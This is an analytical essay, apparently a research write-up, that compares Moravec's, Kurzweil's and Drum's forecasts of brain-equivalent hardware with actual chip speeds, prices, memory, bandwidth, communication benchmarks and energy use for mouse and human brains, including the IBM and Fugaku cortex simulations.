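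In his 1998 paper, Moravec raised the brain estimate to 10^14 and predicted that cheap machines would reach it in the 2020s. The tenfold increase alone would have delayed the $1,000 computer by about five years, from 2030 to 2035. But he had also updated his chart with data from the 1990s, and the doubling time had fallen from 18 months to 12, which more than offset the higher estimate. He also thought the largest supercomputers were within a factor of 100 of the brain and would be more than powerful enough in another decade.

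He chose $1,000 for the main forecast because a machine that does a person's work makes economic sense only if it costs less than the person. He thought nobody would dedicate a $20 million supercomputer to imitating one human. The history of his field also supported using a low budget. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, Moravec (1998) wrote that AI researchers had $10 million machines in the mid-1960s, $1 million machines in the 1970s and $10,000 workstations by the late 1980s. Their budgets shrank as fast as prices fell, so for decades they were stuck at about 1 MIPS. The formula works only if the budget stays fixed, so it would have failed for AI researchers in those years.

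### Kurzweil's dates

In 2001, Kurzweil gave both 2020 and 2023 as dates for affordable hardware, but only 2023 follows from his formula. By that formula, $1,000 would buy only 1.1 × 10^15 cps in 2020, about an eighteenth of his estimate for the human brain. He introduced the 2020 date as being in line with his earlier predictions, so he probably carried it over from his 1999 book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, without recalculating. His date of 2010 for supercomputers fits a doubling every year, because he expected IBM's Blue Gene to reach 10^15 cps by 2005, which left a factor of 20, or a little over four doublings.

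Kurzweil also predicted in the essay that $1,000 of computing would match about a thousand human brains by 2030. His formula gives about 140 brains for that year and a thousand in 2032.

In the 2005 appendix, Kurzweil halved the brain estimate to 10^16 and kept both the formula and the date of 2023. Halving the estimate removes one doubling, which moves the formula's answer from late 2023 to late 2022, and "around 2023" covers both. Other dates from about the same time differ from the appendix. The timeline in Computerwoche gives 2020 for the same 10^16 cps. According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, Kurzweil predicts in the main text of the 2005 book that $1,000 will buy about 10^17 cps in the early 2030s, whereas the formula reaches that level at the end of 2025. At one doubling a year, his prediction implies 10^16 cps in the late 2020s. The dates given or implied in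 his work from this period therefore range from 2020 to the late 2020s.

His date for machine intelligence has moved much less. In 1999 he predicted that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, which requires a machine to converse by text as convincingly as a person. He repeated the date in 2005 and 2024, although by 2024 he measured a doubling time of sixteen months instead of less than a year.

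### Drum's dates

Kevin Drum, a journalist at *Mother Jones*, brought the date of 2025 to a wide audience two years before Tim Urban did. In an interview reported in *Your Brain = Lake Michigan* (Wood, 2013), he put the brain's computing power at 10 petaflops, or 10^16 FLOP/s, and expected an average computer to match that by 2025. The title comes from his comparison with Lake Michigan, whose volume he put at about 10^16 fluid ounces.

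In a passage quoted in The Daily Beast's *The Robots Are Coming!* (2013), Drum wrote that computers had reached a thousandth of the power of a human brain. To match a brain by 2025, they needed ten more doublings in 12 years, or one every 14 months. ConservativeHome, a British political website, explained that his comparison starts in 1940 and has computers improving by a factor of 10^16 by 2025, provided Moore's law continues. That is 53 doublings in 85 years, or one every 19 months. At that pace, the last ten doublings would have finished in 2029. At Moore's pace of one every two years, they would have finished in 2033. Urban also put computers at a thousandth of a brain in 2015, so his date of 2025 required an even faster pace of one doubling a year.

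In Mother Jones' *Human Power Computers Are Not Too Far Over the Horizon* (2018), Drum tripled his brain estimate to about 30 petaflops and guessed that affordable computers with that power were "another decade or so" away. By affordable he now meant that almost any AI researcher could pay for one, rather than that everyone would have one on their desk. The higher brain estimate accounts for only about two years of the delay, because he had found that the price of computing fell sevenfold in four years, or by half every 17 months. Allowing a larger budget should have brought the date forward again. He may have been allowing for costs that most forecasts leave out. His chart multiplied the price of the cheapest chips by several hundred, and he warned that a real machine also needs power supplies, cooling and circuits to connect the chips, which raise the cost dramatically.

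### What changed with each revision

The table lists the hardware dates. Where a forecaster gave a number of years, it shows the equivalent calendar date. The last column compares each forecast with the same person's previous one.

| Forecast | Brain estimate, per second | Machine and price | Date | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1974 | 10^12 | A million linked chips, a few billion dollars | About 1984 | |
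| Moravec, late 1970s | 10^12 | Supercomputer | Late 1990s | Smaller budget |
| Moravec, *Mind Children*, 1988 | 10^13 | Supercomputer, $10 million | Before 2010 | Higher brain estimate |
| Moravec, *Mind Children*, 1988 | 10^13 | Personal computer, $1,000 | By 2030 | Higher brain estimate, much smaller budget |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10^14 | Supercomputer, tens of millions of dollars | By about 2008 | Higher brain estimate, faster trend |
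| Moravec, 1998 | 10^14 | Cheap computer, about $1,000 | 2020s | Higher brain estimate, faster trend |
| Scientific American (Moravec), 1999 | 10^14 | Typical PC | About 2030 to 2040 | Slower trend, not stated |
| Kurzweil, 2001, from earlier predictions | 2 × 10^16 | Personal computer | Around 2020 | |
| Kurzweil, 2001 | 2 × 10^16 | $1,000 | Around 2023 | Date taken from the growth formula |
| *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, 2005 | 10^16 | $1,000 | Around 2023 | Brain estimate halved |
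| Wood (Drum), 2013 | 10^16 | Average computer | 2025 | |
| Mother Jones (Drum), 2018 | 3 × 10^16 | Computer that most AI researchers can afford | About 2028 | Higher brain estimate, larger budget |

Between 1974 and 1998, Moravec's forecast for the cheapest machine he considered moved about 40 years later. His brain estimate rose a hundredfold, but the change in budget had a larger effect. Reducing the budget from about $3 billion to $1,000 requires 21.5 halvings in the price of computing, while the higher brain estimate requires 6.6. The transistor prices he charted in 1974 were halving every 18 months. At that pace, the smaller budget adds 32 years to the original date and the higher estimate adds 10, which moves the date from 1984 to 2026.

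## Comparing a single chip with a mouse's brain

The forecasts in the last section are for a human brain. A mouse's brain has about 1,400 times fewer neurons and weighs about 3,300 times less, so hardware should match it 10 to 12 doublings earlier, or 16 to 18 years at one doubling every 18 months. The claim about the mouse was therefore for an earlier date, and we can now check it against two decades of chips.

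### The size of a mouse's brain

Herculano-Houzel, Messeder and colleagues (2015), in *When larger brains do not have more neurons*, counted the neurons in the brains of 19 male mice. They broke the brains down into a suspension of loose cell nuclei, counted the nuclei in small samples under a microscope, and used an antibody to identify the ones from neurons. The average brain weighed 0.45 grams and had 47.5 million neurons, with a range of 38.9 to 63.6 million. These figures leave out the olfactory bulb, which processes smells and adds about 3 million neurons.

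Most writers use a higher number. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* gives 63 to 70 million for adult mice, based on earlier studies. The whole difference is in the cerebellum, which has about 52 million neurons in those studies and 31 million in the 2015 count. Age may explain part of the difference, because the 19 mice were two months old and the number of neurons keeps rising until about 15 weeks. The comparisons below use 70 million. With the lower count, every mouse figure based on neurons would fall by about 30 percent.

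The number of synapses is less certain, because nobody has mapped them all. The largest piece of mouse brain reconstructed in full detail is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, in which software detected 523 million synapses. At that density, a whole brain of 420 to 460 cubic millimetres would have a little over 200 billion. This is probably too high, since parts of the brain are mostly nerve fibres. Kurzweil's 1,000 connections per neuron would give 70 billion. The true number is probably within a factor of two or three of 100 billion (10^11).

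### Scaling the human estimates down

The table scales three estimates for the human brain down to a mouse brain. One column scales by brain weight (0.45 grams for a mouse and 1,500 grams for a human). The other scales by number of neurons (70 million for a mouse and 100 billion for a human, the round number that Moravec, Kurzweil and Carlsmith all used).

| Estimate | Human brain, per second | Mouse, by weight | Mouse, by neurons |
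|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 10^14 | 3 × 10^10 | 7 × 10^10 |
| Carlsmith | 10^15 | 3 × 10^11 | 7 × 10^11 |
| Kurzweil | 2 × 10^16 | 6 × 10^12 | 1.4 × 10^13 |

Weight is the natural basis for scaling Moravec's estimate to a mouse, because he scaled up from the retina by volume. In 2000, he put a gram of rat brain at about 50,000 MIPS, which would give a mouse about 23,000 MIPS, or 2.3 × 10^10 instructions per second. In the same article, however, he described a future robot with "a mouselike 100,000 MIPS", over four times as much. He was probably only loosely matching robot generations to animals.

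For Kurzweil, the neuron column is calculated by applying his formula to a mouse, multiplying 70 million neurons by 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second per connection.

Carlsmith's figure can be checked without scaling down from the human brain. Models of energy use in rodent cortex use an average of 4 spikes per second for each neuron, more than the 0.1 to 1 that Carlsmith used for people. If that rate held throughout the brain, 10^11 synapses would receive 4 × 10^11 signals per second. At one operation per signal, this is close to the 7 × 10^11 in the table. The agreement is only limited support for the figure, because both numbers come from counting signals and Carlsmith's full range for the human brain, scaled to a mouse, runs from 7 × 10^9 to 7 × 10^13.

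Scaling linearly between brains of different sizes is doubtful because they don't have the same density of neurons. A mouse has more than twice as many neurons per gram of brain as a person. According to BioNumbers' *Comparative cellular composition of the brains of six rodent species*, brain weight grows almost 200-fold from the mouse to the capybara, but the number of neurons grows only 22-fold. Scaling a mouse estimate up to a capybara by weight would therefore give about nine times as much computing as scaling it by neurons.

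Brain volume is a poor guide to the number of neurons, partly because bigger rodent brains have bigger neurons (Herculano-Houzel, Mota and Lent, 2006, *Cellular scaling rules for rodent brains*). The relationship between volume and cell number also differs between groups of mammals, which is why *Cellular scaling rules for the brain of afrotherians*, a study of the group that includes elephants, calls volume a misleading guide to the number of cells. Even within one species, among the 19 mice, those with heavier brains did not have more neurons.

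Which column is better depends on whether a large neuron does more computing than a small one, which Moravec and Sandberg disagreed about. Both columns may be too low, because a mouse has to see, keep its balance and find food just as a larger animal does, and some of that work may not shrink in proportion to the brain. Still, the choice of column changes the result by a factor of only 2.3, while Kurzweil's estimate is 200 times Moravec's.

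### When chips passed the mouse figures

The next table lists a sample of single chips. The speeds are peak rates, and most of the figures are those the makers gave at launch. The V100's price comes from Carlsmith. The LX2 is the processor in LineShine, a Chinese supercomputer that Feng, Lyu and colleagues used to simulate networks the size of a human brain (*CerebroSim*, 2026). The last column shows which mouse figure, if any, each chip was the first in the table to reach.

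| Chip | Year | Peak FLOP/s (precision) | Memory | Launch price | Mouse figure reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel Core 2 Extreme X6800 | 2006 | 4.7 × 10^10 (32-bit) | Separate | $999 | Moravec, by weight |
| Nvidia GeForce 8800 GTX | 2006 | 3.5 × 10^11 (32-bit) | 0.75 GB | $599 | Moravec, by neurons; Carlsmith, by weight |
| AMD Radeon HD 4870 | 2008 | 1.2 × 10^12 (32-bit) | 0.5 GB | $299 | Carlsmith, by neurons |
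| AMD Radeon R9 290 | 2013 | 4.8 × 10^12 (32-bit) | 4 GB | $399 | |
| Nvidia V100 | 2017 | 1.6 × 10^13 (32-bit), about 10^14 (16-bit) | 16 GB | About $10,000 | Kurzweil, by weight and by neurons |
| Nvidia RTX 3080 | 2020 | 3 × 10^13 (32-bit) | 10 GB | $699 | |
| Nvidia RTX 4090 | 2022 | 8 × 10^13 (32-bit) | 24 GB | $1,599 | |
| AMD MI300X | 2023 | 1.3 × 10^15 (16-bit) | 192 GB | Not published | 10^11 synapses at one byte each |
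| Nvidia RTX 5090 | 2025 | 10^14 (32-bit) | 32 GB | $1,999 | |
| Nvidia Blackwell Ultra | 2025 | 2.5 × 10^15 (16-bit) | 288 GB | Not published | |
| LX2 | 2026 | 6 × 10^13 (64-bit) | 32 GB fast, 256 GB ordinary | Not published | |

In arithmetic speed alone, a single chip passed Moravec's estimate for a mouse's brain in 2006, Carlsmith's by 2008 and Kurzweil's in 2017. The claim that a chip matched a mouse's brain in the 2010s is reasonable by all three estimates, but by two of them a chip had already done so before 2010. By 2025, Nvidia's fastest chip had nearly 200 times the speed that Kurzweil's formula gives for a mouse's brain, though at 16-bit precision.

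Kurzweil forecast how much computing a fixed sum of money would buy, so his forecasts need to be checked by price rather than against a single chip. His price curve reaches 1.4 × 10^13 calculations per second for $1,000 in late 2013. In November of that year, AMD began selling the R9 290 for $399. Cards worth $1,000 had a combined peak rate of 1.2 × 10^13 calculations per second, so his date for the mouse was very nearly right.

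This result seems inconsistent with the slow growth that Epoch measured, but it includes the one-time gain from switching from ordinary processors to a graphics chip, the R9 290. The comparison also favors him, because it counts two and a half graphics cards without the computer they need, and assumes that they run at full speed.

Urban's statement that $1,000 computers had beaten the mouse brain by 2015 holds up about as well. He also said those computers had a thousandth of the computing power of a human brain. The two statements are nearly equivalent, since a mouse has about 1/1,400 as many neurons as a person.

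### Fitting the mouse into memory

In 2008, the Radeon HD 4870 was fast enough to meet the mouse-brain estimate based on Carlsmith, but it had too little memory to store the synapses. At one byte per synapse, 10^11 synapses take up 100 gigabytes, and the card had half a gigabyte. The first accelerator on the list above with enough memory is the MI300X, which came out fifteen years later.

One byte per synapse is also optimistic, since it covers only the strength of the connection. A program has to store which neuron each synapse leads to as well, and telling 70 million neurons apart takes 27 bits, or more than three bytes. It has to store still more if signals take different times to arrive or if the strengths of the synapses change with learning.

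The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* estimates that simulating a mouse's brain requires 1 to 2 terabytes of memory and about 10^14 FLOP/s. The estimate covers every neuron, with up to five compartments in each, so the FLOP/s figure is well above Carlsmith's scaled one. One Blackwell Ultra is fast enough, but holding the model would take four to seven. Schons estimates that even the simplest simulation of a mouse's brain would need about 20 GPUs. He doesn't say which kind, but 20 GPUs with 80 gigabytes each, a common size for AI chips in the early 2020s, would hold 1.6 terabytes, so his number probably reflects memory rather than speed.

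A program can get around the memory shortage by recomputing the connections from a formula instead of storing them, as Izhikevich's did. Feng and colleagues describe earlier software that does this on GPUs, and they use a version of it. This method could let one chip run a network with as many synapses as a mouse's brain. But a particular mouse's memories depend on how its own synapses have changed, and a formula for typical connections doesn't contain those changes, so the program would need memory to store them.

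### Chips rated by their neurons

Some of the best-known comparisons with a mouse involve neuromorphic chips, whose circuits imitate neurons and synapses. They compare the number of artificial neurons with the number in an animal, rather than measuring operations per second.

In 2015, IBM showed a system built from its TrueNorth chips with 48 million artificial neurons. TechRadar's *IBM harnesses the power of the rodent for its latest AI chip* repeated a description of it as "the computational equivalent of a mouse's brain". The number of neurons is close to the 47.5 million that Herculano-Houzel and colleagues counted in a mouse's brain that year, but the system needed 48 chips to reach it, because each chip has one million neurons.

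The article's headline is about a chip, and its text gives the number of neurons in the whole system alongside the transistor count (5.4 billion) and power use (70 milliwatts) of a single TrueNorth chip. A reader could easily conclude that one chip equalled a mouse's brain, although it has only about a seventieth of a mouse's neurons. Reports like this may be one source of the single-chip claim.

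The synapse counts match less well. Each TrueNorth chip has 256 million synapses, or 256 per neuron, so 48 chips have about 12 billion, roughly an eighth of the 10^11 in a mouse. IBM invited academics and government researchers to a training camp to write software for the system, mostly for recognising images or speech. The system ran this software on very little power, which was the practical reason for building it.

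Darwin Mouse, which Zhejiang University and Zhejiang Lab in China unveiled in 2020, has about the right number of synapses for a mouse's brain but too many neurons. Borak reports in the South China Morning Post that it has 120 million neurons and 100 billion synapses on 792 chips. Each chip holds about 150,000 neurons, or 0.2 percent of the number in a mouse's brain.

Pan Gang, who led the project, said that ordinary computers lose time moving data between memory and arithmetic circuits. A neuromorphic chip keeps the two together, as a brain does. This is a sensible way to reduce the delay, but matching the number of neurons in a mouse's brain is very weak evidence of ability, because the artificial neurons are much simpler than real ones and what the network can do depends on how someone has connected and trained it.

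### Simulations of mouse cortex

Two groups have used supercomputers to simulate a mouse's cortex at roughly full size. IBM did it in 2007. In November 2025, a team from the Allen Institute in Seattle and several Japanese institutions reported another simulation, run on the supercomputer Fugaku.

| | IBM, 2007 | Fugaku, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | 4,096 processors of a Blue Gene/L | 145,728 nodes, or about nine tenths of Fugaku |
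| Neurons | 8 million | 9 million |
| Synapses | 50 billion | 26 billion |
| Detail | Each neuron a simple unit that fires | Hundreds of compartments per neuron |
| Time to simulate one second | 10 seconds | Up to 32 seconds |

Press reports said the IBM simulation covered half a mouse's brain or a whole cortex. Modha (2007) was more exact in *Towards real-time, mouse-scale cortical simulations*, writing that one hemisphere of the cortex has roughly 8 million neurons and that his team had simulated that many, with 6,300 synapses each. The 2015 count found only about 10 million neurons in both hemispheres together, so the model was closer to a whole cortex than he thought. It had about a ninth of the neurons in the whole brain.

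*Digital Twin Brain*, a 2023 paper on simulating the human brain, lists several larger networks that IBM later ran with the same program. It reports that one with 16 million neurons and 8,000 synapses per neuron took 33.6 seconds to compute each simulated second. A model on the scale of a rat's cortex took 65 seconds and had 58 million neurons, not far short of the number in a whole mouse's brain. The neurons in both networks fired several times more often than in the 2007 simulation, which adds to the computing required.

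### Why a simulation needs so many processors

IBM's 2007 model needed surprisingly little arithmetic. Its eight million neurons each fired about once a second, and each spike went to 6,300 synapses, which makes 5 × 10^10 signals per simulated second. At one operation per signal, a GeForce 8800 GTX, a graphics card from the year before, could in principle have done this arithmetic seven times faster than real time. IBM's 4,096 processors took ten seconds to simulate one second. Each processor ran at 700 million clock cycles a second and handled about 1.2 million signals a second, so it spent more than 500 cycles on each signal.

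IBM needed the large machine mainly for its memory. The model took up most of a terabyte, or roughly 20 bytes for each synapse, and would have filled about 1,400 of those graphics cards. Once a model is spread over thousands of processors, they also have to send each other data on which neurons have fired.

Feng and colleagues explain why supercomputers are bad at this. In their simulation of a network the size of a human brain, the average message was 357 bytes long, but the links between processors reach full speed only with messages of several thousand bytes. They calculated that sending such short messages uses about 4 percent of a link's capacity. The signals also cause problems inside each processor. A neuron's synapses lead to targets scattered across memory, so the processor must keep fetching data from new places, and two parts of the program may try to update the same neuron at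 once. The program has to either make one of them wait or arrange the work beforehand to prevent the conflict.

These problems would be much smaller for a program that did a mouse's tasks using a method better suited to GPUs. The slow simulations are therefore weak evidence that Carlsmith's or Moravec's estimates are too low. But they show that a chip's peak rate is a poor guide to whether it could simulate a mouse's brain.

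The Fugaku simulation also needed a great deal of arithmetic because of its biological detail. Feng and colleagues cite an estimate that it ran at 7.31 × 10^15 FLOP/s. If it sustained that rate for all 32 seconds, simulating one second of cortical activity took about 2.3 × 10^17 operations, far more than any single chip on the list can perform in a second. That total is more than 300,000 times Carlsmith's scaled figure for the entire mouse brain, although the simulation covered only about an eighth as many neurons.

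The simulation used less than 2 percent of Fugaku's rated speed of 4.4 × 10^17 FLOP/s. At the full rate, the same operations would have taken about half a second per simulated second, which is faster than real time. Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute told GeekWire that running 32 times slower than real time was impressive, because very detailed simulations are often thousands of times slower, even when they are much smaller.

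### What the simulations did

Neither simulation behaved like a mouse, and neither group said that it did. The IBM team made up its network's wiring instead of copying a real animal's. The synapses could strengthen or weaken depending on the timing of spikes, but the network had no body and no task to learn. KurzweilAI's *Mouse cortex simulated on supercomputer* (2007) quotes the researchers as saying they had seen lifelike patterns, such as groups of neurons forming on their own, but in other, smaller models. Just keeping a large network active was an achievement, because the activity dies out or spreads out of control if the synapse strengths are slightly wrong.

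The Fugaku model is much closer to biology. The researchers built it from the Allen Institute's measurements of real cells and connections, and it simulates the voltage in each part of a neuron's branches. The Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations is changing how we study the brain* describes a simulation of the cortex in its resting state, when the animal isn't doing anything in particular. The team hopes to use the model to study how seizures spread and how Alzheimer's disease damages networks of neurons.

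The model's synapses can't learn, it leaves out neuromodulators (chemicals that change how whole groups of neurons respond), and it has no detailed input from the senses. It also has no brainstem and no cerebellum, where most of a mouse's neurons are. Arkhipov stressed that building a model on a supercomputer "does not mean that such a model is complete or accurate". A simulated resting cortex can't show what a real mouse does, such as finding its way around, remembering what has hurt it, recognising rivals by scent and building nests.

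A faster computer wouldn't fill these gaps, because the team lacks the data. The piece of visual cortex that researchers have reconstructed is about 0.2 percent of a mouse's brain. In 2023, the Wellcome Trust, a British research foundation, estimated that mapping the whole mouse brain would take up to 17 years and cost $200 million to $300 million for imaging, plus $7 billion to $21 billion for people to correct the results. Schons now thinks it would take about five years and $100 million, because new methods make neurons easier to trace and software can do most of the correcting.

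A complete map would still not show how strongly each neuron responds to its inputs. Researchers have to record from living animals to measure that. The largest recordings so far cover about a million of a mouse's 70 million neurons, at only two images a second, which is too slow to pick out individual spikes.

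## Comparing hardware with a human brain in 2023 to 2025

Whether hardware matched a human brain by 2023 or 2025 depends much more on the brain estimate and the budget than on the exact year. The machines to compare, with their speeds in operations per second, are:

| | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 worth of graphics card (32-bit) | 5 × 10^13, from an RTX 4090 at $1,599 | 5 × 10^13, from an RTX 5090 at $1,999 | 5 × 10^13, from an RTX 5090 at $1,999 |
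| One data-centre accelerator (16-bit) | 1.3 × 10^15, AMD MI300X | 2.5 × 10^15, Nvidia Blackwell Ultra | 2.5 × 10^15, Nvidia Blackwell Ultra |
| Fastest ranked supercomputer (64-bit) | 1.2 × 10^18, Frontier | 1.8 × 10^18, El Capitan | 2.2 × 10^18, LineShine |

The table lists peak rates and launch prices for the cards and accelerators. For 2026 it reuses the 2025 chips, so newer ones may do somewhat better. Accelerators of this kind sell for $10,000 or more, and the supercomputers cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

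The supercomputer speeds are measurements from TOP500, which ranks machines twice a year by how fast they solve a huge set of equations. El Capitan's figure is from TOP500's *November 2025* (2025). LineShine took first place in June 2026 while running at about 80 percent of its peak rate, according to IT-Online's *Chinese debutant is world's most powerful supercomputer* (2026).

The grid below compares these speeds with five brain estimates. Each cell shows the machine's speed in 2023, 2025 and 2026 as a multiple or fraction of the estimate.

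| Brain estimate, per second | $1,000 | One accelerator | Fastest ranked supercomputer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 (Moravec) | Not met: 1/2 in all three years | Met: 13, 25, 25 | Met: 12,000, 18,000, 22,000 |
| 10^15 (Carlsmith) | Not met: 1/20 in all three years | Met: 1.3, 2.5, 2.5 | Met: 1,200, 1,800, 2,200 |
| 2 × 10^16 (Kurzweil) | Not met: 1/400 in all three years | Not met: 1/15, 1/8, 1/8 | Met: 60, 90, 110 |
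| 10^18 (every synapse updated each millisecond) | Not met: 1/20,000 in all three years | Not met: 1/800, 1/400, 1/400 | Met: 1.2, 1.8, 2.2 |
| 10^21 (neurons with detailed branches) | Not met: 1/20 million in all three years | Not met: 1/800,000, 1/400,000, 1/400,000 | Not met: 1/800, 1/550, 1/450 |

No cell changes from "not met" to "met" between 2023 and 2026. The top left cell comes closest to being met. Some cheaper cards offer more speed per dollar than the two in the table, but less than twice as much, so $1,000 still buys a little less speed than Moravec's estimate.

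The bottom right corner is less certain because the ranking leaves out most of the computers that AI companies use. Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* reports that only 27 new machines joined the list of 500 in November 2026, the fewest since the list began in 1993, as new hardware went to AI data centres instead. About 400,000 Blackwell Ultra chips have a combined peak of 10^21 operations per second at 16 bits. AI companies were building data centres of roughly that size by 2026, so the peak speed of the largest may meet even this estimate.

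### What $1,000 bought

Kurzweil predicted that $1,000 would buy 2 × 10^16 calculations per second around 2023, but it bought about 1/400 of that in 32-bit arithmetic. The gap is nearly nine doublings, which would take about 15 years at the pace that Epoch AI measured for recent AI chips. Halving the brain estimate, as Kurzweil did in 2005, removes only one doubling. Drum's forecast that an average computer would reach 10^16 FLOP/s by 2025 missed by a similar margin.

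Low-precision arithmetic narrows the gap a lot but doesn't close it. Graphics cards have separate circuits for neural networks, which do far more operations per second on shorter numbers. Nvidia rates the RTX 4090 at about 6.6 × 10^14 operations per second at 8 bits, so in 2023 $1,000 bought 4 × 10^14. That meets Moravec's estimate but is only 1/50 of Kurzweil's. The RTX 5090 does about 1.7 × 10^15 at 4 bits, or 8 × 10^14 for $1,000, which is just short of Carlsmith's estimate and 1/24 of Kurzweil's. Nvidia advertises twice that rate for programs in which half the numbers are zeros in a fixed pattern. At that rate, $1,000 buys enough to pass Carlsmith's estimate, but still only 1/12 of Kurzweil's.

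Four bits can represent only 16 values. Carlsmith guessed that 8 bits would be enough for a brain, so the 4-bit figures probably overstate the hardware's performance relative to a brain.

These low-precision circuits are the closest match to the simple neural-network calculations that Kurzweil had in mind, and they make the two cards 8 to 16 times faster. Even the 100-fold gain he expected would have left his forecast for 2023 short by a factor of four.

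A more realistic firing rate gives a brain estimate of 10^14. With that estimate, his date would have been right, because $1,000 bought that much 8-bit arithmetic in 2023. But using it replaces his forecast with an easier one, and the comparison still relies on peak arithmetic rates.

A larger budget changes the result more than precision does. In *Preliminary prices for human-level hardware*, Grace (2015) argued that $1,000 is far too low a limit, because a computer that replaces a $50-an-hour worker for three years should be worth about $1 million. She estimated that renting 10^16 FLOP/s cost $1,000 an hour at the time, and expected the price to fall to $100 an hour in about four years.

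By 2023, hardware cost much less than that. About 240 RTX 4090s can reach 2 × 10^16 FLOP/s at 32 bits. At launch prices they cost $385,000, or $15 an hour if they run continuously for three years. Electricity and the computers that hold the cards would add to this, but probably not enough to exceed Grace's $1 million. So hardware that matched Kurzweil's estimate was affordable by 2023 if "affordable" means cheaper than a well-paid worker, but not if it means $1,000.

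### Memory

One Blackwell Ultra does arithmetic two and a half times as fast as Carlsmith's estimate for a human brain, but it has far too little memory to hold one. At one byte each, 10^14 synapses take up 100 terabytes. The chip has 288 gigabytes, so storing the synapses would take about 350 chips. At the RTX 5090's price, $1,000 buys 16 gigabytes, about 1/6,000 of what the synapses need.

Supercomputers have plenty of memory. Feng and colleagues report that LineShine has 22,680 nodes, or separate computers, each with 64 gigabytes of fast memory and 512 gigabytes of ordinary memory. The total is 13 petabytes, 130 times the 100 terabytes.

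As with the mouse, though, most simulations need more than one byte per synapse. With 86 billion neurons in the brain, the number identifying a synapse's target neuron alone takes nearly five bytes. The human-scale model that Feng and colleagues ran on LineShine needs at least 4,608 nodes, which have a total of 2.7 petabytes of memory, or about 27 bytes per synapse. The total is close to the top of the 2025 brain emulation report's range of 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes.

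These comparisons apply to a computer that stores each of a brain's connections. A computer that only matches what the brain can do may need much less memory. If Byrnes is right that an adult's knowledge fits into 100 gigabytes, a single accelerator has had enough memory to hold it since 2023.

### Bandwidth

A Blackwell Ultra can read about 8 terabytes a second from its memory, so reading all 100 terabytes of synapses once a second takes the bandwidth of 13 chips. The requirement grows in proportion to how often the program reads each synapse:

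| Reads of each synapse per second | Data moved per second | Blackwell Ultras needed for bandwidth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 terabytes | 13 |
| 200 (Kurzweil's firing rate) | 20,000 terabytes | 2,500 |
| 1,000 (an update every millisecond) | 100,000 terabytes | 12,500 |

If each synapse is read once a second, memory bandwidth isn't the main problem, because the 350 chips that hold the synapses could read all of them 28 times a second. At Kurzweil's rate of 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, bandwidth becomes the main problem. Eight chips can do that much 16-bit arithmetic, but delivering the data takes 2,500, assuming that each calculation uses a new byte from memory. A program could need fewer chips by using each byte several times before fetching the next, as AI programs do when they process many requests together, but a simulation of one brain has few opportunities to do that.

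Supercomputer operators also run a test called HPCG, in which most of the numbers in the equations are zero and the processors spend most of their time fetching data. IT-Online reports that LineShine leads this ranking with 2.2 × 10^16 FLOP/s, 1 percent of its speed in the main TOP500 test. By this measure, the world's fastest supercomputer barely reaches Kurzweil's estimate and is 45 times too slow for 10^18 FLOP/s. El Capitan led the November 2025 ranking with 1.7 × 10^16, so no machine in the ranking had reached Kurzweil's figure before 2026.

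HPCG uses 64-bit numbers, and a brain model could use shorter ones, which are quicker to fetch. The true figure for brain-like work is therefore probably somewhat better than the HPCG figure, but much worse than the one in the grid.

### Communication

AI Impacts compared brains with computers in TEPS (traversed edges per second), which is the score in a benchmark called Graph500. The computer searches a huge random network by starting at one point and following every link outwards, and its score is the number of links it follows per second. In AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS*, each synapse counts as a link and each signal as one trip along it:

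1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 synapses × 0.1 to 2 spikes per second = 0.18 to 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS

AI Impacts gave two main reasons for using this measure. The first is that signals between neurons are easier to count than operations, since nobody knows how much computing a neuron does with a signal. The second is that communication may well be what limits both brains and large computers. The number of connections a computer needs grows faster than its number of processors, and AI Impacts estimates that the brain uses at least a tenth of its energy on communication.

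The comparison depends on several assumptions:

- Communication inside neurons is not a large part of the total.
- Following a link in the benchmark is about as much work as delivering a spike. A spike could carry more information if its exact timing matters, though one of the authors expected this to make a difference of less than a factor of two.
- Neurons that fire often have about as many synapses as neurons that rarely fire. If they have more, the brain handles more signals than the formula gives.
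- The shape of the network makes little difference. Points in the benchmark's networks have about 32 links each, while neurons have thousands, but AI Impacts expected the search time to depend mostly on the total number of links.

AI Impacts didn't discuss one other difference. The benchmark counts only the total time, whereas a brain running in real time has to deliver each signal within milliseconds. A computer could score well and still deliver individual signals too slowly.

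When AI Impacts made the estimate, the record was 2.3 × 10^13 TEPS, already just above the bottom of the brain's range. Fugaku later reached 2 × 10^14, according to Graph500. Nvidia reports that its own run on 8,192 H100 chips reached 4.1 × 10^14 TEPS and ranked first on the 31st Graph500 list. That is 23 times the bottom of the range and about two thirds of the top. The network searched in that run had 35 trillion links, about a third as many as a brain with 10^14 synapses, and at that speed the search would take less than a tenth of a second.

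The cost forecast has been less accurate. In 2015, AI Impacts estimated that brain-level communication cost $4,700 to $170,000 an hour. It guessed that the price would fall below $100 an hour between 2022 and 2029, assuming that TEPS per dollar would grow tenfold every four years.

If an H100 rents for $2.50 an hour, the record-setting cluster costs about $20,000 an hour, and a brain's worth of TEPS costs between $900 and $32,000 an hour. At that rental price, the cost has fallen about fivefold in a decade, compared with the roughly 300-fold fall expected from AI Impacts' trend. This is only a rough check, because teams attempting records care more about speed than cost. A cluster just big enough to match the low estimate of the brain's TEPS would probably be cheaper per TEPS, but it would have to be nine times cheaper to reach $100 an hour.

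### Energy

LineShine draws 42.2 megawatts, the same as 2.1 million brains at 20 watts each. It performs 52 billion FLOP/s per watt, so 20 watts provides about 10^12 FLOP/s, a hundredth of Moravec's estimate. Germany's JUPITER Booster, the most efficient of the five largest supercomputers, is only about 20 percent more efficient than LineShine, according to figures in Tom's Hardware.

Those are 64-bit speeds, and AI chips are much faster at low precision. A Blackwell Ultra draws about 1,400 watts. Scaled down to the brain's 20 watts, it would perform 4 × 10^13 operations per second at 16 bits and 2 × 10^14 at 4 bits. At that power, a current chip reaches Moravec's estimate only at its lowest precision, and it doesn't reach any of the higher estimates.

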